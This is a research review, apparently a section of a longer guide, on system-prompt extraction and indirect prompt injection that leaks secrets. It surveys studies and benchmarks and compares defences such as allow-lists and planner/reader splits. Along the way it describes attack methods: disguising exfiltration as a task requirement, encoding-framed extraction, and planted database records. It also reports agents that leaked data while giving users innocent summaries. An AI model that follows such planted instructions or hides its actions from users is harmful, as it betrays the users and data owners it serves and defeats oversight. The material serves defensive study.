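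Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them to follow a developer's restriction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. A rule against disclosing the prompt would normally qualify. Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, and should not deceive them in ways they would object to. Openly refusing to show the prompt satisfies these rules, but falsely claiming that no prompt exists might not. The constitution also tells Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information, not commands, so a request for the prompt in an invoice should have no authority.

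### A guarded code in 363 models

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested how well models keep to this ranking in a study named Nevan. They used the 363 text models in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, as of October 6, 2026. Every model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. The attacker was an AI agent running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a researcher steered it for part of the campaign. The agent could send any message, read the reply and try again. A leak counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

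The code leaked from 296 of the 363 models on the list, or 82%. The researchers "discarded" 17 others that they could not test, for example because the model handled only audio, required proof of age or was no longer available. The remaining 50, which they call "pending", answered normally but had not leaked the code by the end of the campaign. Without the 17 discarded models, the rate is 296 out of 346, or 86%. The rate for the full list would also have been 86% if all 17 had leaked, so the discarded models make little difference.

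A single leak was enough to count a model, and the agent could keep trying, so neither percentage is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Both percentages also give a little-used role-playing model the same weight as one with millions of users.

Most models leaked the code early. The first prepared request, a single message, got it from 116 models, and six more prepared approaches raised the total to 234. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and got the code from another 59. After that, the researcher steered the agent through the remaining models, but about 2,700 more conversations produced only one more leak.

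Roughly half of the 50 models that kept the code secret are from OpenAI, including the GPT-6 family. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also kept it secret, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 leaked it. This would fit with better training on which instructions take priority, but the study did not look for causes. The improvement is also uneven, since GPT-5 kept the code secret but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues warn that resisting their agent does not prove that a model would resist other attacks.

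The experiment had no comparison group without the prohibition, so it cannot show how much the prohibition helped. The prompt also didn't say what the code meant. A model might be less likely to reveal the code if the prompt called it a bank password, but the researchers left that question for later work.

### Whether consistent answers prove that a prompt was recovered

Zheng and colleagues tried to recover whole prompts from 41 commercial models, as they stood in January 2026. Their agent had 28 fixed conversational strategies, half of them single messages and half longer exchanges. It favoured strategies that had already worked on that model but sometimes tried ones it had rarely used. It was limited to 20 attempts per model.

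The researchers had no copy of most of these prompts to check the answers against. They measured consistency instead, using software that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers. The score was

C = (S_same + S_different) / 2,

where S_same is the similarity between answers obtained with the same strategy, and S_different the similarity between answers obtained with different ones. An extraction succeeded if C was at least 0.7. All 41 models passed.

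This 100% is a weaker result than it looks, because in 68% of cases the recovered text gave only the model's basic identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A model could produce much of that from its training alone. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and only xAI's Grok gave its prompt's exact wording.

Answers can also be consistent but wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six never named the right one, whichever strategy the agent used. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training on text from other companies' models.

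A recovered text may be genuine without being the system prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document describing its values. Anthropic confirmed that the document was real, but the model had learned it in training. A consistency score could not have distinguished it from a prompt.

The evidence is better where the recovered text can be compared with an original. The text recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published, and text recovered from part of Claude Code had a similarity of 0.94 to text taken from the program's files. For Codex CLI, an open-source programming tool, the similarity was only 0.67. In tests with known prompts, consistency correlated strongly with true similarity (0.94), so it is a useful sign that a model is describing something stable. Zheng and colleagues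 acknowledge that for prompts with no public original, consistency measures agreement and not accuracy.

### How much the wording of a prohibition matters

In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues gave four leading models known prompts with three levels of protection. With no prohibition, the recovered text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the original. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this by 6.0%, to 0.676. A longer instruction that described the known kinds of attack and how to respond to them lowered it by 18.4%, to 0.587. On Claude Opus 4.5, similarity was slightly higher with the plain instruction (0.616) than with no instruction (0.600).

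These percentages measure the quality of the recovered text, not the number of leaks the instruction prevented. A similarity score of 0.587 also does not mean the attacker recovered 59% of the prompt.

Models that refuse a direct request may still comply with an indirect one. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 prompts containing sensitive details and kept the 46 that no model disclosed when asked directly. They then framed the request for disclosure as a formatting or encoding task. In the most effective category of these requests, GPT-4.1 mini leaked 98% of the time, Llama 3 8B 96% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74%. A developer who tests a prohibition only by asking the model for its prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that the prohibition works.

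Sahu and colleagues also had another model rewrite each prohibition as explicit rules that covered partial and reworded disclosure and put confidentiality above any user request. For the same category of requests, the leak rate fell to 11% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67% on GPT-4.1 mini, but only to 76% on Llama 3 8B.

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, automated the search for better wording. A language model proposes five short texts to add to the end of the prompt, and software tests each against 50 attacks and a set of ordinary questions. The best texts and their scores then go back to the model, which writes five more, for up to ten rounds. The score to minimise is

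F = L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U).

L measures how much of the prompt the attacks recover, with most weight on the worst case. U compares the quality of ordinary answers with and without the added text, and equals 1 when the quality is unchanged. The second term is zero when U is at least 0.9. Below that, it heavily penalises text that protects the prompt by making the model less useful.

Jawad and Brunel then tested the finished texts on attacks that the search had not used. In the largest comparison of different attack types, 59 attacks targeted 30 prompts of the kind used in real applications. Another model judged whether each reply gave away the prompt's meaning:

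| Model | No prohibition | Plain prohibition | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

Ordinary answers were about as good as before. These are large gains, but an average success rate of 5% over 59 attacks still means about three successes per prompt, so an attacker who could try the whole list might well get through. Jawad and Brunel also used a fixed list of attacks, so they did not test an attacker who changes approach after a refusal, as the agents in the other two studies did. They leave longer conversations to future work.

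They also compared their method with a filter in ordinary code that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words of the prompt. On GPT-4.1 mini, the filter cut leaks from 59% to 3%, slightly better than the optimised text. Such a filter reliably stops exact copying, but it doesn't stop replies that disclose the prompt's meaning in other words. When the attacks asked for the prompt in another language, 48% succeeded against the filter and 6% against the optimised text.

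### Longer prompts and hidden output

Nevan's prompt was a few lines long, but commercial prompts can run to thousands of tokens. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an existing attack on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from a personality description of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of over 4,000. The attack recovered less with each step up in length and complexity. It also recovered less when software hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed only the final answer, as many products do.

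The prompts in the top two levels also contained defences, so the levels differed in more than length. Some of the longest prompts came from public collections of leaked prompts, so outsiders had apparently already obtained them from working products. Complexity seems to make extraction slower and less complete, but not to prevent it.

Li and colleagues built a stronger attack that recovers a prompt in sections. On GPT-4o, it recovered an average of 31% of each prompt's key terms, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. On six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer, the figure ranged from 4% to 77%. The agent with the lowest figure had very wordy tool descriptions.

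Their results are also a reason to be cautious about similarity scores. On one phone agent, an older attack scored 74% for similarity in meaning but recovered no key terms. *Just Ask* computed similarity with different software, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a score above 0.7 may be weak evidence that the attacker has the details that matter.

A plain prohibition worked better here than in *Just Ask*. With it, the new attack recovered 15% of key terms, down from 50%. Li and colleagues point out that they had not designed any of the attacks to get around a defence. Two older methods, which infer the prompt from a model's descriptions of itself and its work, recovered few key terms with or without the prohibition.

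### From a conversation to a planted document

All of these experiments meet two of the three conditions for a leak, because the secret is within reach and the attacker has a channel through the model's replies. They measure the third, whether the model eventually complies. Someone who plants text in an invoice is usually in a weaker position. They get one attempt each time the service reads the text, and they may never see the answer, so they cannot tell whether the model refused or almost complied. The model should also give the document's instructions lower priority than the user's, although the work on role confusion shows that models do not always do this.

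Nevan's overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a hostile document would succeed. The success rate of its first prepared request is a closer match, because the agent sent one message without adapting it to the model. That message worked on 116 of the 346 testable models, about a third. However, the message came from the user and asked about a prompt with nothing else in it, so the figure does not apply directly to a hostile document such as an invoice.

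An attacker can make up for some of these disadvantages, because anyone can open an account with the invoice service, or with another product built on the same model, and refine a text there before putting it in a document. Most of the successful conversations in Nevan took only one message, so an attacker could in principle put such a message in a document.

Li and colleagues came closer to the document case because their agents read the attacker's text from a web page and typed their answers. But the attacker could still see those answers and revise the text, and the target was the agent's prompt. Trials that plant a secret beside a hostile document measure the remaining risk more directly.

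### The dispute over whether a prompt is a secret

OWASP's 2025 guidance tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their results and advise leaving out of the prompt anything its owner would not want users to see, however strongly the prompt forbids disclosure.

Others think the prompt is property worth protecting. Jawad and Brunel call it the "secret sauce" that turns a general model into a distinctive product, and note that people buy and sell good prompts. Li and colleagues call it key intellectual property, because a rival who copies it may be able to reproduce the service at almost no cost.

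A leaked prompt may also help with later attacks. In a test by Li and colleagues on GPT-4o, an injected instruction succeeded 13% of the time on its own and 77% of the time with a prompt that their method had recovered. The wording of the instruction also changed, and a further result suggests that this accounted for part of the increase. The rate still rose to 41% when the added text came from a method that had recovered almost no key terms.

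OWASP's main claim is that a prompt cannot reliably be hidden, and the other side's is that leaking one does harm. Both can be true, and the evidence for OWASP's claim is strong. Besides the experiments, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite public collections of prompts from more than 30 AI products and a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, notes that many supposed OpenAI system instructions also circulate publicly.

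Some companies disclose at least part of their instructions. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI has released Grok's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI to openness about the important rules behind its consumer products, mainly through the Model Spec itself. But these companies also own the models, so their prompts are a small part of what they sell. A small firm whose product is largely a prompt would lose more by publishing it, but it can move some of what makes the product valuable into code and data that the model never receives.

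Telling a model to keep its prompt secret is still worthwhile where disclosure would be a nuisance rather than a disaster. The instruction stops many people who simply ask, and it makes the model less likely to quote internal instructions in an ordinary answer. Better wording can also make the prompt harder to copy. But the instruction can't protect an access token, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, so tokens and other keys belong outside the prompt.

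Business rules need a similar test. In the invoice service's original wide request, an instruction to keep the prompt secret might stop a curious customer from learning that invoices under $5,000 need no approval, but a supplier could still work out the limit by noticing which invoices get paid quickly. If the company's code picked some invoices under the limit at random for review, knowing the rule would help a fraudster much less.

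## Experiments with secrets planted beside a hostile document

Researchers measure how often a hostile document succeeds by putting a made-up secret and an attacker's text in the same request, giving the model an ordinary task, and checking whether the secret leaks.

### How a trial works

*The Framing Gap*, which Md Habibur Rahman and Jaeho Kim of Gyeongsang National University published in August 2026, follows this design. Their agent receives a policy, a session token, a web page and a harmless task, such as summarising the page. The policy allows the agent to send the token only to one trusted server and forbids showing it to the user. The attacker writes the page but controls nothing else and doesn't know the token.

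The agent then makes a single decision, either to finish with a reply to the user or to call a tool that sends data to a web address. The tool is a dummy that records what the agent tried to send without opening a connection. Software counts a leak if the token appears in the reply or in a message to any server except the trusted one. The agent has no use for the token in this task, so a leak is easy to recognise.

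Each trial pairs the hostile page with a clean one. The attack counts as a success only if the agent leaks the token on the hostile page but not on the clean one, which excludes leaks that would have happened anyway. The attack success rate is the share of trials that are successes.

Many of the measured rates are close to 0% or 100%, where the usual margin of error is unreliable, so Rahman and Kim use a formula called the Wilson interval. If no attack succeeds in n trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is

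z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

If no leaks occur in 20 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 16%. With no leaks in 200 trials, it could be as high as 1.9%.

The interval doesn't account for the attacker's wording, which turned out to matter a great deal, or for variation between runs of the same experiment. GPT-4o leaked the token 51 times in 160 trials in one run and 64 times in another, with nothing changed. The rates were 31.9% and 40.0%, a difference of about 8 points. The paper calls this a swing of about 13 points, but 13 is the difference in the number of leaks.

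### The same leak, worded differently

Rahman and Kim began with ten kinds of overt attack, including plain commands, text hidden in the page's code and a fake policy notice, and ran each kind 20 times. GPT-4o leaked nothing in the 200 trials. The smaller GPT-4o mini leaked in 10% of them, all from one kind of attack that worked every time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, leaked in 19.5%. A developer who ran only these tests might conclude that GPT-4o could safely read strangers' pages.

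The researchers then kept the attacker's goal but changed how the page described it. Some pages presented the token as a technical detail that the task required, and others made the attacker's server look like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of 160 trials across eight pages, including one undisguised page for comparison. Two of the pages worked in all 20 of their trials. GPT-4o mini leaked the token in 62.5% of trials, but one of the two pages that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on it.

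Disguised pages also caused leaks much more often than overt ones on three of the four small open models. The largest increase was on Google's Gemma 2 9B, where the leak rate rose from 22.0% to 86.2%. The exception was Mistral 7B, which leaked in 26.0% of the overt trials and 27.5% of the disguised ones.

Rahman and Kim think GPT-4o leaked the token because it did not interpret these pages as requests for disclosure. In one trial, the agent reported that it was posting the page's content to "the trusted collector", which was the attacker's server. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly reports that the most effective attacks outside the laboratory increasingly resemble social engineering, in which fraudsters tell people plausible stories.

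The 40% describes eight particular pages and is not a general rate. To see how much the wording mattered, the researchers wrote five new versions of each of the two most effective pages and ran each version ten times on GPT-4o. For one page, the new versions succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, averaging 52%. If an attacker picks versions at random from those five, the chance of at least one leak is 52% with one version, 82% with two and 96% with three.

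The 96% depends on which page the attacker starts from. Five new versions of the other page succeeded between 0% and 70% of the time and averaged 14%, so only one of them worked at all. Three of the five picked at random would include the working one 60% of the time, so the attacker would succeed 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7).

Finding a page that worked was also harder than rewording one. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new disguises, expecting some to work, and GPT-4o leaked nothing in 130 trials. When they changed one detail in a page that already worked, the success rate reached 60% for one of the changes. Most people who write a hostile document from scratch may therefore fail, but a working page that circulates among attackers is easy to adapt.

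### What the confidentiality policy contributed

The experiment on a guarded code in 363 models did not test them without a ban on disclosure. Rahman and Kim made that comparison for hostile documents by removing the policy from GPT-4o's prompt. Overt attacks still failed every time. Disguised ones succeeded in 38.1% of trials, compared with 31.9% with the policy, and the intervals overlapped. The policy therefore made little difference. GPT-4o's caution seemed to depend more on the wording of the attacker's page than on the developer's instructions.

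GPT-4o leaked nothing in 120 trials under a more detailed policy, which listed specific things the agent must not do with the token and added that these prohibitions applied "in any form". With the list but without that phrase, GPT-4o leaked in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%). This is higher than the 31.9% for the plain policy, but the figures come from separate runs of different sizes, so they do not show that the list increased leaks.

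There is little reason to leave out the broad clause, since adding it has almost no downside. But Rahman and Kim consider it the least dependable of the defences that worked, because it protects the token only if the model treats each new disguise as covered by the clause. They could not test this properly because their new disguises failed even against the plain policy.

The experiments also tested a detector, a separate call to GPT-4o mini that only judged whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged the disguised pages in all 80 checks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. The same model had leaked the token in 62.5% of trials when it was the agent. It could recognise these attacks when told to look for them, but often missed them while doing another task. The detector's prompt described this kind of attack, so its perfect score is an upper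 limit on what a general detector would achieve.

### Comparing defences on one agent

Rahman and Kim compared several defences on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, using the disguised pages:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Policy, task and page arrive together | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel | The page arrives under its own role label | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | The model has had training to ignore instructions in that channel | 32.5% |
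| Planner/reader split | The planner never sees the page, and the reader never holds the token | 0% |
| Destination allow-list | Code blocks messages to any server except the trusted one | 0% |

SecAlign, a 2025 method, fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to make it favor the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys an injected instruction. The researchers checked that they had set it up correctly by trying a standard attack that tells the model to print a fixed phrase. The ordinary model obeyed in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. SecAlign therefore worked on the kind of attack it was designed for, but its protection did not extend to an agent with tools and a secret. The agent test was harder than SecAlign's designers had in mind, because the training covers text answers, not tool calls.

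Rahman and Kim conclude that the setups in the first three rows of the table all left a large gap, but they decline to rank them. Each figure comes from one run on one small model with a fixed set of pages, so the table does not show that SecAlign or separate channels make an agent less safe than no defence.

The planner/reader split scored zero by design, since the part of the agent that reads the page has no token to leak. According to the paper, the planner also slipped once in 100 trials, but the paper's totals don't include this. The agent kept 90% of its usefulness, meaning that nine of ten summaries of clean pages named the main people or things on the page. With only ten summaries, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 98%. Summarising is also an easy case, because the planner can choose its action without knowing what the page contains. The drawbacks measured for CaMeL on longer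 tasks were much greater.

The allow-list has zero leaks through the tool by definition, because a leak means that the token went to a server other than the trusted one, and the code blocks every such message. It also blocks legitimate messages to other servers. A service that contacts only a mail provider and an accounting system can list both. If it sends email, however, the list has to name the permitted recipients, because email to any recipient leaves through the same mail server.

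A guard that searches outgoing messages for the secret's text will miss the secret if the model expresses it in a form the guard does not recognise.

Rahman and Kim's tests stop after one decision, so they don't show whether a real agent would try another route after a message was blocked. The token they used also had no legitimate purpose in the task. Sending a token to one server while keeping it from another is a harder and more realistic problem.

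### The same pages on ChatGPT

Rahman and Kim then tested some of the disguised pages on ChatGPT itself. Using their own account, they gave the assistant the made-up token in conversation, put the pages on the public web and asked for summaries. The assistant leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, although two of the disguises had worked every time on GPT-4o through the developer API. Usually it summarised the page. On a fourth page, written for this test, it recognised the request and refused.

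The upper end of the interval for 48 trials is 7.4%, so the result is good evidence that ChatGPT resisted the attack but doesn't show that it is immune. The researchers could not tell what stopped the leaks. ChatGPT may have been running a different model, or it may have had a stricter system prompt, a filter on its browsing tool or a separate injection detector. The test also had no connector attached and covered only leaks in the visible reply, which may be the easiest channel to protect.

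The difference between the two results matters more to the invoice company than the product's zero, because the company builds on the programming interface, where the pages worked. It can't assume that it gets the protections of the provider's own product. Likewise, a failure in the bare model is poor evidence that the product would fail.

### Leaks that the visible answer does not show

In those trials the user had asked for the page, but many assistants also fetch pages automatically. When a message contains a link, the service retrieves the page's title and description to build a preview and puts them in the model's context. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether text in such a preview could make an agent send out a secret.

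The researchers, who work at eBay, put a made-up API key in the context of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and gave it a tool for making web requests. The user always asked for a summary of a page. The researchers tested 16 combinations of the hostile text's position, the way the agent reached the page and the complexity of the instruction, with 30 runs each. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 runs with clean pages.

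Simple instructions led the agent to contact the server in 99% of runs, and in 96.7% the first request carried sensitive data. More elaborate instructions, designed to be harder to notice, led it to do so in 77% of runs. It is less clear how much data the attacker obtained in these runs, because the paper reports sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of them but in the first three requests in only 15.8%, which is impossible under its own definition. The headline figure is therefore better evidence that the agent obeyed the page than that the attacker received the whole secret.

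In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user looked harmless. The agent made its web request, then produced a summary that didn't mention the request. Developers and filters that check only the agent's answers would miss almost all of these leaks. Recording what the tools do, as both experiments did, catches them.

Lan and colleagues tested each defence 30 times on one attack combination that had always succeeded without defences. A system prompt warning never to follow instructions from web content reduced the success rate to 66.7%. Tagging the page as untrusted data made no difference, and using both reduced the rate to 56.7%. A destination allow-list reduced it to zero, although the agent still tried to contact the attacker in every run.

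Filters that looked for secrets in outgoing addresses also let nothing through, but that result is hard to interpret. The agent attempted a request in 23.3% of runs with one filter and in none with another. Such filters act after the model has written a request, so they shouldn't have affected how often it tried. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious requests when monitored, but they do not explain how it could have known about the filter.

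The experiment's setup favoured the attacker because the key was in plain view, the system prompt contained only the format for tool calls, and the model was small. Lan and colleagues argue, however, that stronger models might be at greater risk because they use tools and follow instructions more reliably. Rahman and Kim's results with overt attacks suggest the opposite, since GPT-4o resisted the plain commands that Llama 3.1 8B often obeyed. Their disguised attacks are more consistent with Lan and colleagues' argument, because those attacks worked by looking like part of the task.

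They also point out that data can leave through an address on the allow-list if a permitted site can forward visitors elsewhere or if an attacker takes over part of that site.

### Following data instead of recognising it

Some agents have to contact addresses that nobody can list in advance. For these agents, both papers recommend taint-tracking, an older software security technique that marks data and follows it through a program. As with the labels in CaMeL and FIDES, anything computed from a marked value is also marked. The check at each point where data leaves the program uses only the marks, so it doesn't have to recognise the data itself.

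The papers apply the marks to different things. Rahman and Kim would mark the secret and block any outgoing message derived from it, whatever form the message takes. Lan and colleagues would mark the text from outside, so that a web page cannot influence where a request goes or what it contains unless a person approves. CaMeL and FIDES use labels for both purposes.

Such marks are hard to use with language models. In ordinary code, a programmer can see which values go into a calculation. A model's next word may depend on anything in its context, so to be safe, a tracker has to mark everything the model writes after reading a marked value. If the agent in these experiments held its token in the prompt, every message it wrote would carry the secret's mark, and it could send nothing to an outside address. The designs that avoid this keep the marked value out of the model's context and have ordinary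 code handle it with the mark attached.

Taint-tracking also requires access to the service's internals. A customer who buys a finished assistant can restrict its network connections from outside, but can't see which inputs led to a particular message. Neither paper tested taint-tracking, so the evidence for it comes from the systems that use labels.

### One record that exposes others

The secret in these trials was a single token, but the invoice service is more likely to leak the user's other documents. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case by planting text in one database record and checking whether the agents would send out the contents of other records.

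Their system copies a common business design. A coordinating agent, the orchestrator, passes parts of the user's question to specialised agents, including one that searches an employee database and one that sends email. The database has a public table, which anyone in the company can query, and a private one containing social security numbers. Access control in ordinary code keeps users without the right privileges out of the private table, so an attacker can't get the numbers by asking the system directly.

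The attacker, who lacks access to the private numbers, plants an instruction in a public record, for instance by filing a complaint that the company stores automatically. Later, a privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in, and the database agent reads the planted text. It retrieves the private numbers, which it is allowed to do because it is now acting for a privileged user, and tells the orchestrator to send them on. The orchestrator then has the email agent send them to the attacker, and no agent has exceeded its permissions.

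Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one that used knowledge of the database's structure and one that did not. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes and repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if it sent the right data to the right address. Without knowledge of the structure, the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded about once in every 7 to 9 questions, depending on the database. The rate was about once in 14 to 20 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and once in 34 to 56 on GPT-4.1.

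OpenAI's o4-mini leaked only when the attacker knew the structure, and then only once in 500 questions on the smallest database. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked by email. The number of records made no consistent difference.

These averages cover attacks of very different quality, and an attacker would use the best. One of the ten attacks worked on GPT-4.1 about once in every 10 to 17 questions. Even a weak attack may eventually succeed in a busy office. If 100 employees each ask one question a day, and the planted record comes up every time, an attack that works once in 500 questions would cause a leak every five days on average.

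A resistant model did not protect a system in which another model read the database. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the system leaked about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini rephrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, and Claude Sonnet 4 saw only the rephrased version.

Claude Sonnet 4's resistance also depended on how the attacker tried to get the data out. In a version without the email agent, the attacker wanted the private numbers copied into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 did this about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training had made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular. Developers looking for outbound channels should therefore include any place where the agent can write and a less privileged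 person can read.

Users might notice these attacks more often than those on the eBay team's agent, because the attacks also made answers to harmless questions less accurate. On the medium database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of harmless questions correctly without an attack, but only 65% when a record contained one.

The database agent in the experiment had to search for the private records, which helps the defender. In the invoice service, the wide request gives the model twenty documents at once, so the attack needs no search. The same remedies apply to both. Access control did not help in the experiment because the agent was working for someone with legitimate access. Naik and colleagues recommend checking each message between agents but did not test this. A list of permitted email recipients would have stopped the emails, since the attacker's address was outside the company.

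### Results for current models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist injection much better. The most useful figures come from the security company Gray Swan, whose benchmark gives an attacker up to 15 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a comparison on this benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) report that comparison. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with results for newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* summarise those results.

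| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | 64.7% | December 2026 |
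| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open weights) | 94.3% | December 2026 |

In the December results, Anthropic's newer models came close behind Gemini 4. The July and December results may come from different attacks, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between the best closed models and the two open ones is too large to dismiss for that reason. A company that runs an open model on its own servers, perhaps to keep invoices away from an outside provider, may therefore be choosing a model that is far easier to hijack.

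OpenAI's models scored higher in the company's own tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in October. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for GPT-5.6, which failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content than through the chat.

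GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's indirect tests. The number of attempts could explain why this looks inconsistent with the 20% in Gray Swan's results. A model that fails 3% of the time on each attempt has a 37% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁵) of failing at least once in 15 independent attempts. Anyone comparing published rates needs to know how many attempts the attacker had.

In a test of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model with extended reasoning on, but none succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic added safeguards outside the model. According to The Space Lab, these safeguards check what the model reads for injections, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before the model takes them. The safeguards are part of Anthropic's software, so a developer who calls the model directly should find out which apply.

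These benchmarks measure whether an attacker can make an agent do something harmful, such as deleting files, buying the wrong item or leaking data, so their rates don't directly give the chance that a planted secret escapes. Gray Swan's July comparison used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and screens, none of which resembles a plain extraction call.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is closer to office work, with long tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Data theft is one of the attacker's aims. PromptArmor, which sells security services, calls it the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker also records successful attacks against that model.

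### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Real attackers can study a defence and adapt their attacks to it, which a fixed set of attacks does not test. Rahman and Kim cite two 2025 studies, by Zhan and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attackers evaded defences that work by reading the hostile text, including detectors.

Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results from November 2025, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate for ten would have been 38%, close to the measured rate, but the rate for a hundred would have been more than 99%, far above it. Some situations evidently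 resist almost every attack while others fail after a few attempts, so a benchmark's average may be a poor guide to any particular service.

Human attackers do better than fixed lists of attacks because they learn from failures. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several leading AI companies. The attackers had to get an agent to do something harmful and keep the user from noticing, much as the eBay team's hostile pages did. In total, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Because there were so many attempts, this doesn't show that an ordinary attacker would succeed.

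OpenAI has automated the process with GPT-Red, a model trained to attack its other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. During training, it earns a reward for causing a failure, and the defending models earn one for resisting and still finishing their task, so both improve. In a copy of an earlier Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with only a small share for human attackers.

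In one test of data theft, OpenAI set GPT-Red against a programming agent running GPT-5.4 mini, on ten tasks that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red extracted sensitive data in more of the tasks than GPT-5.5 did when instructed to attack. The result compares the two attackers, but ten tasks are too few to estimate reliably how often such an agent leaks data.

OpenAI uses the attacks to train its released models. An early version of GPT-Red generated text that imitated a model's own reasoning, and this fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, which agrees with the work on role confusion. The same method now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against that model in 0.05% of attempts. These are large improvements, but the 0.05% comes from testing GPT-5.6 Sol with the attacker used to train it, and the same model scored 20% on Gray Swan's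 test.

Google similarly tests Gemini continuously with attacks that adapt to it, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that engineers can't solve indirect injection once and move on.

Adapting an attack helps much less against a destination allow-list or a reader that has no access to secrets, because neither defence depends on recognising the attack. The attacker has to find a mistake in how the developer set them up, and developers can look for such mistakes with ordinary security testing before an attack.

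## Tests of credential vaults and log redaction

The invoice service needs its mailbox token to fetch mail. A credential vault lets the service use the token without showing it to the model. Logs need protection too, because a service that logs its model requests also logs any secrets in them.

### How a token spreads from a prompt

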